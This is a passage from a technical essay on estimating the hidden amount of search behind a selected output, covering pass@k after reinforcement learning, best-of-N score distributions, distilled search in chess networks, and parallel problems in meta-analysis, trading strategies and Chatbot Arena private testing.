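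A better method is to find the k at which the base model's average pass@k equals the trained model's average pass@1. This requires the base model's full pass@k curve. Without it, one can make a rough estimate by assuming that the base model's success rates follow a beta distribution that matches both 10.2% and 69.1%. Under that assumption, the trained model's 28.3% corresponds to between five and six base-model tries, rather than three.

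Even this number assumes that training has the same effect as k tries on every problem. Results from 2026 contradict that assumption.

### Problems that training makes harder

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, describes two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 tries each. After training, the model solved the first in 105 of 128 tries and the second in none. One try from the trained model is equivalent to about 15 base tries on the first problem, but seems to be equivalent to less than one on the second. Best-of-k sampling cannot produce that second result, because extra tries never lower the chance of success.

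Differences like these help explain how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k. A problem with a success rate of 1% has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 tries. If training cuts the success rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%. The expected number of problems solved drops by only about 0.01 at k = 1, which gains on other problems can easily offset, but by about 0.9 at k = 256.

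Yang also found that the evidence for such crossovers was weaker than the published curves suggested. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required simultaneous evidence of an early gain and a later loss. Nine public trained models were tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, by a narrow margin, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had studied, whose curves all appeared to cross.

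The token limit can change the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the trained model. Unfinished answers usually count as wrong, so a low limit can make training look more valuable than it is. This pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an apparent crossover without statistical support at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

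On 1,060 new problems with the 32,000-token limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed clear crossovers, with the first loss between about 11 and 63 tries. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no supported loss up to 128 tries. In each of the smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once and the trained model never solved. The trained models usually finished their answers to these problems properly, but more than half the time they gave the same wrong answer. Removing the 33 problems eliminated the crossover, but removing the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved did not.

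Yang then trained several versions of one small model and tested them on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 tries on the hardest ones. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 tries, and at 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems. Only one of the four met Yang's full standard of evidence for a crossover. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout and led by 24 problems at the end.

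*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies used across many problems, with training shifting probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, every gain in average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

Suppose strategy A solves three-quarters of the problems, strategy B solves the rest, and the base model chooses each half the time, so each try has a 50% chance of solving any given problem. If training raises the use of A to 90%, average pass@1 rises from 50% to 70%. But with three tries, the base model solves 87.5% of problems on average and the trained model only 81.7%. One try by the trained model is as likely to succeed as 3.3 tries by the base model on A's problems, but only 0.15 tries on B's.

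The result depends on that specialization. In Liu's example, each strategy is best for some problem, but one is nearly as good as the others on every problem, so training can improve the average without making any problem harder. A crossover also requires the losses to include the hardest problems. Such exceptions may be why Yang's larger models showed no loss, though a crossover beyond 128 tries is also possible.

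### Lucky answers and new solutions

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k overstates how well base models reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. Another language model checks the reasoning several times. The trained model scored well even when its reasoning had to pass every check.

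Lucky answers probably inflate some of the mathematics results but are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest solvable problems in one school-level test. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

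Ordinary reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because there is no successful answer to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The model had solved half of these problems only after many tries and had not solved the other half in 256 tries. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

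Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 tries, and the models solved 226 of these after the new training. Some of these gains may be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 0.1% goes unsolved in 256 tries 77% of the time. But only 38 problems went from solved to unsolved, and luck alone is unlikely to produce such a large imbalance. The worked solutions gave the models information they could not have gained by selecting among their own answers. If a trained model solves a problem that its base model would never solve, k is infinite for that problem, however little searching the training involved.

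## More candidates or better candidates: what outputs cannot separate

Inferring a large search from one very good output takes several steps. For an output at the 99th percentile, the argument runs like this:

1. The output scores higher than 99% of the base model's outputs.
2. The base model produces an output this good about once in 100 draws.
3. Whoever produced the output drew every candidate from the base model.
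4. They returned the candidate with the highest score.
5. So they probably drew many candidates, and 100 is a reasonable estimate.

An auditor with reference samples can check the output's percentile but cannot tell from the score which model wrote the candidates. The auditor can therefore conclude only that N is about 100 if the candidates came from the base model. An implied N of 100 is too small to cast doubt on that assumption, but an absurdly large one, such as a trillion for one answer, would be a good reason to abandon it. The economist Andrew Chen has argued this way about stock-market research.

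Collecting more outputs doesn't show whether there were more candidates or better ones. Let G be the cumulative distribution of scores from the generator that wrote the candidates, so the best of N has the distribution G(x)^N. Even if an observer knows the distribution of the outputs, H, exactly, for any N the best of N candidates from a generator with the distribution H(x)^(1/N) would also have the distribution H. If H is the distribution for the best of 100 base answers, someone could have drawn 100 answers from the base model, ten from a model as good as the best of ten base answers, or one from a model as good as the best of 100.

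Estimating N therefore requires some restriction on the generator. The estimators so far assume that the generator is the base model. A weaker assumption is that the generator may be better than the base model, but by the same amount everywhere. Whether this is enough to recover N depends on the shape of the null distribution.

### Score distributions for which the two are identical

Suppose the null is a Gumbel distribution, one of the three limit laws for maxima, with location μ and scale s:

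F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/s))

Raising this to the power N puts a factor of N in front of the inner exponential. Since N = e^(ln N), the factor can move into the exponent:

F(x)^N = exp(−N·e^(−(x−μ)/s)) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ−s·ln N)/s))

If scores follow a Gumbel distribution with scale s, the best of N scores follows the same distribution moved up by s·ln N, with the same spread and shape. Taking the best of 100 adds 4.61s to every quantile, or about 3.6 standard deviations. A generator whose answers all score 4.61s higher than the base model's would produce exactly the same distribution of scores without any selection.

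If the generator is better by δ and someone takes the best of M answers from it, the total shift is δ + s·ln M. Solving for N gives

implied N = M·e^(δ/s)

An observer can estimate only the product of search and quality from outputs. A generator one standard deviation better than the base model multiplies the implied N by 3.6. With a million outputs, the observer could estimate the product very precisely but would still have no evidence about how it splits between the two. The likelihood ratio between any two splits with the same product is exactly 1, so the observer's prior odds on them stay the same.

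Seeing the runners-up as well as the best answer hardly helps to tell more candidates from better ones. The five best of 1,000 base answers have nearly the same joint distribution as the five best of 100 answers from a generator that is better by 2.3s. In the two sets, the average gaps between values of T = −ln u differ by at most 4%.

The Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail, gives a matching result for scale. With F(x) = exp(−(x/s)^(−α)) for positive scores,

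F(x)^N = exp(−(x/(s·N^(1/α)))^(−α))

so selection multiplies every quantile by N^(1/α). If α is 2, the best of 100 looks exactly like a single draw from a generator whose scores are all ten times as high. For a Weibull null, which has a maximum score, selection shrinks every gap to the maximum by a constant factor, and a generator that comes closer to the maximum by that factor is again indistinguishable.

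These three families are the only ones for which taking the best of N just shifts or rescales the null, whatever N is. Real reward scores may come fairly close. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* fitted such distributions to reward-model scores for one model's answers to competition mathematics problems and found a reasonably good fit. But the rewards that Jacobson and colleagues studied had thinner upper tails than a normal distribution, while a Gumbel distribution has a fatter upper tail than a normal. The exact equivalence is best treated as a limiting case that some nulls approach.

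### What normal scores reveal

When scores are normally distributed, selecting the best of several draws raises the average and narrows the spread. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the null's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A generator that is uniformly better by 2.5 standard deviations has the same average but keeps a standard deviation of 1. More of its scores fall far below that average, so it beats a fresh draw from the null 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the best of 100.

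Spread cannot be estimated from a single output, but a few outputs are enough to distinguish selection from more candidates from a uniformly better generator. Suppose we have ten outputs and measure each score in standard deviations of its own prompt's null distribution. If each output was the best of 100 candidates, a test at the 5% level would reject the uniformly better generator more than 90% of the time.

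Combinations of more candidates and better candidates are harder to tell apart. The best of 740 answers from the base model and the best of 44 from a generator one standard deviation better have similar averages, but standard deviations of about 0.36 and 0.47. Telling them apart by spread would take around 60 outputs, and would work only if the null distribution is normal far into its tail.

If the observer has only one output and guesses wrong about the generator, the error can be very large. The table uses 1/p, where p is the chance that one draw from the actual generator reaches the observed score.

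| How much better the generator is than the observer assumes | N for a score of 3 | N for a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 740 | 31,600 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 536 | 20,800 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 161 | 4,300 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 740 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 44 |

An observer who overlooks an improvement of one standard deviation overestimates N 17-fold at a score of 3 and 43-fold at a score of 4. At a score of 4, even an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations, which would be easy to miss, distorts the estimate more than the sampling error from 1,000 references. A modest model update between collecting the references and producing the output could cause an improvement of this size.

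*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives one case where a better generator would keep the same spread. If the base model's rewards are normal with variance σ², ideal training under a KL penalty of weight λ raises their mean by σ²/λ and leaves their variance unchanged. The paper compared this distribution with simulated best-of-n sampling, choosing λ so that both peaked at the same reward. The best-of-n distribution was narrower, and it kept narrowing as n grew.

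The same paper found, however, that real reward scores for a single prompt usually formed two clusters, each roughly normal. With such scores, a better generator can have a smaller spread than the best of several answers from a worse one. Suppose half of the base model's answers are wrong, with an average score of 0, and half are right, with an average score of 4, and the standard deviation within each half is 1. The standard deviation of all the answers is 2.2. A new model that always answers correctly averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of three base answers averages about the same, 3.9, but has a standard deviation of 1.5, because all three are wrong one time in eight. An observer who treated a narrow spread as a sign of selection would wrongly conclude that the new model's answers were the selected ones.

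The test based on spread also depends on the score scale. Replacing each score by −ln(−ln u), where u is its percentile, turns any continuous null into a Gumbel distribution without changing how the answers rank. On that scale, selection always shifts the distribution by ln N and leaves its spread unchanged. The test therefore works only if better models improve by a constant amount on the reward model's original scale, and there is no general reason to expect that. Some developers deliberately train models that improve by a constant amount on the Gumbel scale instead.

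### Best-of-N outputs from a single draw

*BOND* presents a Google DeepMind method for training a model to reproduce the best-of-N distribution, so that one draw is enough. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* presents a method with the same goal but a different measure of how closely the model matches that distribution. If the match were perfect, no test on the outputs could distinguish the trained model from a system that draws N answers and returns the best.

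Repeated training can produce an implied N far larger than the number of outputs anyone draws. If each of N outputs is already the best of N, the best of them has the distribution (F^N)^N, the same as the best of N² original outputs. A model trained ten times in a row to match the best of two answers from its previous version would match the best of 1,024 original answers, and after 20 rounds it would match the best of more than a million. The practical version of BOND works roughly this way, generating three answers per prompt at each step: one from the model in training and two from a reference model that slowly follows it. In a summarization experiment, repeated rounds with N = 2 or 4 kept raising the reward, while the reward levelled off under training towards a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16.

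In practice the match is only approximate, because the method judges each answer against just two others. Google used it to fine-tune several open models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Comparing Gemma 1.1's answers with those of the model it started from could well give an implied N above 1, even if there was no search at answer time.

Chess has more extreme examples. The strongest chess networks that play without search learned from a network that uses it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains that developers trained the released network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to predict how often a tree search visits each move. The network plays at up to human master strength while evaluating each position only once. The search took place during training, mostly on positions other than those the network faces in play.

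In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image and video generators to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. Unlike conventional chess software, the models receive no rules and never list or score alternative moves. The better single-sample version finds the right move in 63.9% of 10,000 new puzzles, compared with 5.5% for a random legal move. By the formula for right-or-wrong tasks, one try from this model is worth at least 18 random legal moves with a perfect checker to choose among them.

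Success on difficult puzzles is no better as evidence of search. Razlighi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to find how deep a search each puzzle needs. The video model was right on 42.2% of the 462 puzzles that Stockfish solves only at depth 6 or more. A simple rule that plays a checkmate, the best capture or a check was right on 20.6%, and copying the most common move from similar training positions was right on 18.0%.

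The implied N can also be much lower than the number of candidates drawn. If a developer draws 1,000 answers and selects on something unrelated to the observer's score, the implied N will be about 1. The implied N therefore measures how far the outputs are from a chosen null, and it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the amount of search.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar complaint about measuring optimization in bits, calling the measure "behaviorist". If one button brings about the best possible world and another beside it delivers a taco, pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. This correctly describes the measure, and it is an objection only if someone reads the bits as effort.

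### When distance is enough

Overoptimization means selecting so strongly on an imperfect score that real quality falls. Someone worried about it may not care how an output got its high score. A reward model's flaws do the most damage among answers with extreme scores, and an answer can get such a score through 1,000 draws or through training. On this view, distance from the null is the right thing to measure.

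The claim that outputs cannot separate more candidates from better candidates has good mathematical support when the better candidates come from training on the same reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, as answers get longer, best-of-N sampling with N = e^KL becomes equivalent to the best policy that training could find within that KL divergence. The proof assumes a simplified model that chooses each token independently and a reward that adds up token by token.

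Picking the best of many answers and training a better model can give the same improvement in quality as well as in score. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normal with equal variance, and the total has a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers then averages 2.5, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from lucky error. A model trained ideally under a KL penalty to reach the same average score also gains 1.25 in quality.

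Other score gains don't split evenly between better quality and reward-model error. A model with better knowledge could gain 2.5 entirely through quality, and a model that has learned only to exploit the reward model's errors could gain the same 2.5 with no improvement in quality. The highest of many noisy scores is inflated by luck, while the score of a single draw is right on average. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) relies on this asymmetry to analyze beam search, a method that keeps the highest-scoring partial answers at each step. An observer therefore still needs to know whether the generator improved for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

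Even when selection is the only possibility, the same distance can be safe on one prompt and harmful on another. *Tail Competition* divides answers into right and wrong ones and assumes that the scores within each group are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a small search helps and a very large one hurts, because the most extreme scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The changeover comes at roughly

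N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The changeover comes at about 7 candidates if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. An implied N of 100 is therefore well above the changeover in the first case and far below it in the second. The conditions for a changeover seem to be common. Across several reward models and sets of mathematics and programming problems, right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance. Reward training has the same weakness. The formulas in *Sample, Don't Search* show that, as the KL penalty shrinks, nearly all of the trained model's answers come from whichever cluster has the larger variance.

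The choice between selection and training also affects which reward model works best. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. This is because best-of-N uses only the ranking, while training also depends on the scores differing enough to move the model in the right direction. The difference mainly affects how far training moves the model, so it doesn't contradict the claim that distance matters once the model has moved.

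### Looking inside the network

Outputs alone leave open whether a single pass involves anything like a search, but researchers who have a network's weights can investigate this. The best evidence comes from networks that play games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network represents future moves internally and depends on them for its choice in some positions. A probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy when there was a single best line. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that information reaches up to seven moves ahead, and also found evidence that the network considers several lines, though this varied a lot between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026)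 found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that the computations behind different candidate moves run largely in parallel.

The most detailed account concerns Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning with no built-in planner. The network stores planned moves in particular parts of its memory, and extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path replace it. Erasing the stored plans at each step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the rest of the memory.

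This is clearly a kind of search, but it doesn't give a value for N, because the Sokoban network extends and repairs partial plans rather than drawing complete candidates from a null distribution and ranking them. The evidence is weaker for the visual chess models. A probe of the image model predicted the squares of the opponent's reply with an average precision of 47.8%, compared with 40.9% for a probe given the board and the correct first move. This shows that the model contains some information about the future, but not that the model uses that information.

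A network's internal computation can also be better than its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers before its last layers switch to a safer, worse move. The look-ahead in these cases works much as it does in solved puzzles. Adjusting the network's internal activity to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An observer who saw only the moves would wrongly conclude that the network had never found these solutions.

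## Counting unreported trials in research, finance and leaderboards

Scientists, investors and AI companies also run many trials and show only the best, and people in each field have tried to estimate how many went unreported. Most of their calculations use the same mathematics as the implied N. They also have the same ambiguity, because a striking result can come from a real effect rather than a long search.

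### Unpublished studies

A meta-analysis combines the published studies of one question. If journals prefer positive results, the combined answer is biased, so it helps to know how many unpublished studies exist. A study's p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. This is a tail probability under a null distribution that comes from statistical theory instead of reference samples. With no effect, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the study's design or size.

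Gleser and Olkin used this fact in 1996 to estimate the number of unpublished studies. Eberly and Casella (1999), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Number of Unseen Studies in a Meta-Analysis*, describe the model. Of N studies in all, the m with the smallest p-values reach print, together with a random few of the others. If p_m is the m-th smallest p-value, then

estimate of N = (m − 1)/p_m

This is Johnson's estimator for visible runners-up, applied to studies instead of candidates. The few studies published at random add no information about N. In the strictest version, journals publish only the studies with the smallest p-values and none at random.

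Nobody knows m in practice. To choose it, Gleser and Olkin plot the p-values in order and look for the point where one straight line changes to another. Choosing m from the data means the estimate is no longer unbiased.

Eberly and Casella tried the method on 12 studies of whether lead exposure lowers children's IQ, which Needleman and Gatsonis collected in 1990. Of the seven that measured lead in blood, six have p-values of 0.05 or less and the seventh has 0.68, so m is 6 and the estimate is 5/0.05 = 100 studies. For the five that measured lead in teeth, m is 4 and the estimate is 3/0.12 = 25. The choice of m matters a lot, since m = 3 would raise the estimate for the blood studies to 667.

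If lead has no effect on IQ, as these estimates assume, the 95% interval for the number of blood studies runs from 46 to 230. Eberly and Casella report lower limits of 8 for blood and 7 for teeth, but these can't be right. With eight studies of a harmless substance, the chance that six would have p-values of 0.05 or less is about one in 2.5 million. Their printed formula seems to swap p_m and 1 − p_m, and correcting it gives lower limits of 46 for blood and 11 for teeth.

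### Two other answers for lead

Eberly and Casella's own method doesn't assume that lead is harmless. It supposes that journals publish every significant study and a share ρ of the rest. If a study has probability R of being significant, its probability of publication is

Q = R + ρ(1 − R)

Given Q, the number of studies it takes to get k into print follows a negative binomial distribution. Eberly and Casella put a beta prior on Q and find the distribution of N by simulation. The user has to supply ρ, because it can't be determined from the published studies. With ρ = 0.9, the expected total is about seven blood studies and five tooth studies, so hardly any are missing. With ρ = 0.1, it is 9 to 11 blood studies and 9 to 13 tooth studies, depending on the prior.

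The figures for ρ = 0.1 are probably too low. The method estimates R from the share of published studies that are significant, but selective publication inflates that share. A simple count avoids this problem. If journals publish one nonsignificant study in ten, each published one represents about ten that were conducted. That gives 6 + 10 = 16 blood studies and 2 + 30 = 32 tooth studies.

Robert Rosenthal's fail-safe number, from 1979, is the number of unpublished studies with null results that would make the combined result nonsignificant. Each study's result becomes a Z-value, its distance from zero in standard errors, and the combined Z is the sum of these divided by √k. Adding studies that average zero leaves the sum alone but increases the number under the root. The combined Z falls to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, after

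(sum of Z)²/1.645² − k

extra studies. For the lead data this gives 66 and 16.

| Method | What the number means | Blood lead, 7 published | Tooth lead, 5 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleser and Olkin | all studies, if lead has no effect | 100 | 25 |
| Eberly and Casella | all studies, for ρ from 0.9 down to 0.1 | 7 to 11 | 5 to 13 |
| Rosenthal | extra null studies needed to overturn the result | 66 | 16 |

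The fail-safe number measures how robust a result is. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* points out that it neither identifies nor adjusts for publication bias. Rosenthal suggested treating more than 5k + 10 unpublished studies as implausible, which is 45 for the blood studies and 35 for the tooth studies. Overturning the blood result would take 66 hidden null studies, so it passes this test, but the tooth result fails because 16 would be enough. Eberly and Casella find all three methods reassuring, which seems too generous for the tooth studies.

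*Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* reports that the fail-safe number has had over 2,000 citations and that critics object to how much it varies with the method of calculation. Schonemann and Scargle (2008) report Scargle's conclusion that the number cannot be correct because a central assumption behind it is wrong. The assumption that unpublished studies average a Z of zero is doubtful. If there is no effect and journals take the top 5% of results, the remaining 95% average a Z of −0.11. Using −0.11 instead of zero roughly halves the number of hidden studies needed to overturn the blood result, from 66 to 34.

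Of the three methods, only Gleser and Olkin's gives an estimate that can cast doubt on the method's own assumption. Needleman and Gatsonis argued that human studies of lead are so expensive and attract so much attention that many negative ones were unlikely to go unnoticed. If 93 unpublished blood studies are implausible, the more likely explanation is that lead lowers IQ.

### Several tries within one study

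A researcher can also try several analyses of one question and report the one with the smallest p-value, a form of p-hacking. *A Short Note on P-Value Hacking* (Taleb, 2016) derives the distribution of the smallest of m p-values, including cases with a real effect. Suppose an effect is weak enough that half of all studies of it would have p-values above 0.15. By Taleb's formula for large samples, a single try gives a p-value below 0.02 about 15% of the time, so a researcher would need six or seven tries on average to get one. An observer who assumed no effect would infer about 50 tries.

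How easily an observer can detect p-hacking depends on how the researcher searches. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, compare researchers who stop as soon as a p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05 with researchers who try everything and report the minimum. Stopping early leaves a break in the distribution of reported p-values at the threshold. Reporting the minimum is much harder to detect because it usually shifts the distribution towards zero, as real effects do. The only tests with any power against it check whether small p-values are more common than any mixture of true effects could produce.

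Elliott and colleagues also note that p-hacking and publication bias generally can't be distinguished without further assumptions. If one researcher reports the best of ten independent analyses, the published p-value has the same distribution as if ten researchers each ran one analysis and a journal printed only the best result. An implied N includes both kinds of selection, so it doesn't show whether the researcher or the journal did the selecting.

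### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Someone who tests enough strategies on past data will find one with a high Sharpe ratio even if none of them works. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, give a formula for how high the best of N worthless strategies should be:

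expected maximum ≈ s × [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the normal distribution, e is 2.718 and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.577. The formula comes from the Gumbel limit. The first quantile, the level that one draw in N exceeds, is the location of the Gumbel distribution, and the gap between the two quantiles is its scale. The mean lies γ scale units above the location. For N = 100 the bracket equals 2.53, close to the exact value of 2.51.

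The annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy, estimated from y years of data, has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. With five years of data, the best of 100 worthless strategies should therefore have an estimated Sharpe ratio of about 1.13.

Bailey and López de Prado use the formula to judge a reported ratio when the number of trials, N, is known. An outsider can instead use it to estimate N from the reported ratio. Suppose a fund advertises a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. That is 1.5 × √5 = 3.35 standard deviations above zero, so p is about 0.0004. The expected maximum equals 1.5 when N is about 1,400. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is nearly 1/p, is about 2,500. The two estimates differ because the average maximum is higher than the most probable one, so matching the average gives an N of about 0.56/p. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty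 from a single output, for which the 95% interval runs from 64 to 9,300.

The implied number of trials rises steeply with the length of the record. The same Sharpe ratio implies about 8,400 trials over six years and about 950,000 over ten. These are counts of independent strategies, so a fund that tested many variations on one idea would have needed even more. At some point it becomes easier to believe that the strategy works than that the fund ran so many trials.

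### Fifteen million years of data mining

Chen (2019), in *The Limits of p-Hacking*, applied this reasoning to academic finance. Researchers have published more than 300 factors (variables that help explain stock returns), and many economists suspect that most are products of data mining. Chen assumed that all of them are noise and calculated how much data mining it would take to produce them.

In the model, every tested factor has a t-statistic drawn from a standard normal distribution. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and here it measures the strength of the evidence that the factor predicts returns. The probability of publication depends on the t-statistic's size and can differ between ranges, such as 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Chen chose these probabilities so that the model reproduced the distribution of published t-statistics. Some choice of probabilities will always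 fit, so a good fit is not evidence for the theory.

Under the fitted probabilities, a factor with a t-statistic above 8 gets published almost every time, while one with a t-statistic below 4 has at most one chance in ten billion. In one of the two datasets, with 316 factors, a tenth of the t-statistics exceed 6.34, and noise almost never produces values that large. Overall, a random factor has about one chance in 100 trillion of being published. If 10,000 economists each tested one factor a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year, they would need 15 million years to find 316 publishable factors. A million economists each testing ten factors a second would still need 145 years to find 100.

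Because the conclusion is absurd, Chen rejects the assumption that pure search can explain the whole literature. At least some factors must be real.

Chen models a probability of publication rather than a maximum, so the law F(x)^N doesn't apply directly, but the estimator for runners-up, (r − 1)/Y, gives the same answer. The other dataset has 156 factors, about 16 of which have t-statistics above 8. If all 16 came from noise and nothing that strong went unpublished, the estimator gives at least 15/(6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), or about 24 quadrillion factors in all. This is 154 trillion for each published factor, which matches Chen's figure.

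The agreement also shows how much the result depends on those 16 factors and on the normal distribution at eight standard deviations. Chen justifies normality with the central limit theorem, because each t-statistic averages hundreds of monthly returns, but that argument is much weaker so far into the tail.

In the revised version that Chen published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021, 10,000 researchers who each generate eight factors a day would need hundreds of years to produce the published factors by p-hacking alone. They would test between 3 billion and 30 billion factors, or 10 million to 100 million for each published one. This is at least a million times fewer than in the 2019 version, but still implausibly many. The main evidence is now that dozens of published t-statistics exceed 6. Chen also argues that p-hacking can't plausibly explain the roughly 100 that exceed 4.

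An absurdly large implied N disproves only the hypothesis used to calculate it, here that every factor is noise found by independent trials. A few dozen real factors with very large t-statistics would make N absurdly large even if all the others were false. Chen addresses independence, noting that the average correlation between the returns of published predictors is only 0.03.

Fitting parameters, rather than running many trials, can also produce a high t-statistic. Choosing the best weights for a portfolio of 64 unrelated, worthless assets gives a t-statistic of about 8 on the data used to choose them, in a single calculation. Most published factors are too simple for such fitting to explain their t-statistics. But for a complicated trading strategy, an implied N in the trillions could mean either that the strategy works or that its developer fitted too many parameters.

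### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI companies can select among trials too, by testing several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and releasing the one that scores best. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had been testing many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena. The researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, prompting each anonymous model to identify itself. From the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, along with 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision models. The attributions depend on the models' own answers,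 which didn't reveal the makers of 14 other private models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Chatbot Arena.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't tell from the number of variants how much the final scores gained, and they simulated the gain instead. In their main simulation, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, although in a summary elsewhere in the paper they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants.

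LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary and unrelated to real Arena data. The criticism is fair because the gain is proportional to that spread. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it disappears as new votes arrive.

Much of the disagreement comes from combining gains from luck with gains from real differences in quality. With 3,000 votes, a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If all 50 variants were identical, the best would score about 14 points too high. (Singh and colleagues give 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates the gain.) Scoring that variant again on new votes would remove this gain. But variants usually differ in quality, and any advantage that comes from quality would remain.

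Suppose the true scores of Meta's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use for illustration. The highest-scoring variant would then score about 42 points above the average, with 38 points from being better at winning votes and only 4 from luck. Most of the gain would be real, as LMArena argues, and helping developers find their best model would be useful. But a company with 27 attempts would still have a large advantage over one with a single attempt, as Singh and colleagues argue, and new votes wouldn't remove it.

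"The Leaderboard Illusion" argued that access to private testing was unequal, since it found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several variants, and that it had evaluated nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, with no option to withdraw, and limiting each company to a few private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena adopted neither measure in its reply. It planned to mark a new model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

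The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, is broader in that any score from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants, so readers of the leaderboard still can't correct for it.

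### Testing the estimate where the count is known

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a known N, submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is well within ordinary noise. Even so, four other models ranked between the two copies.

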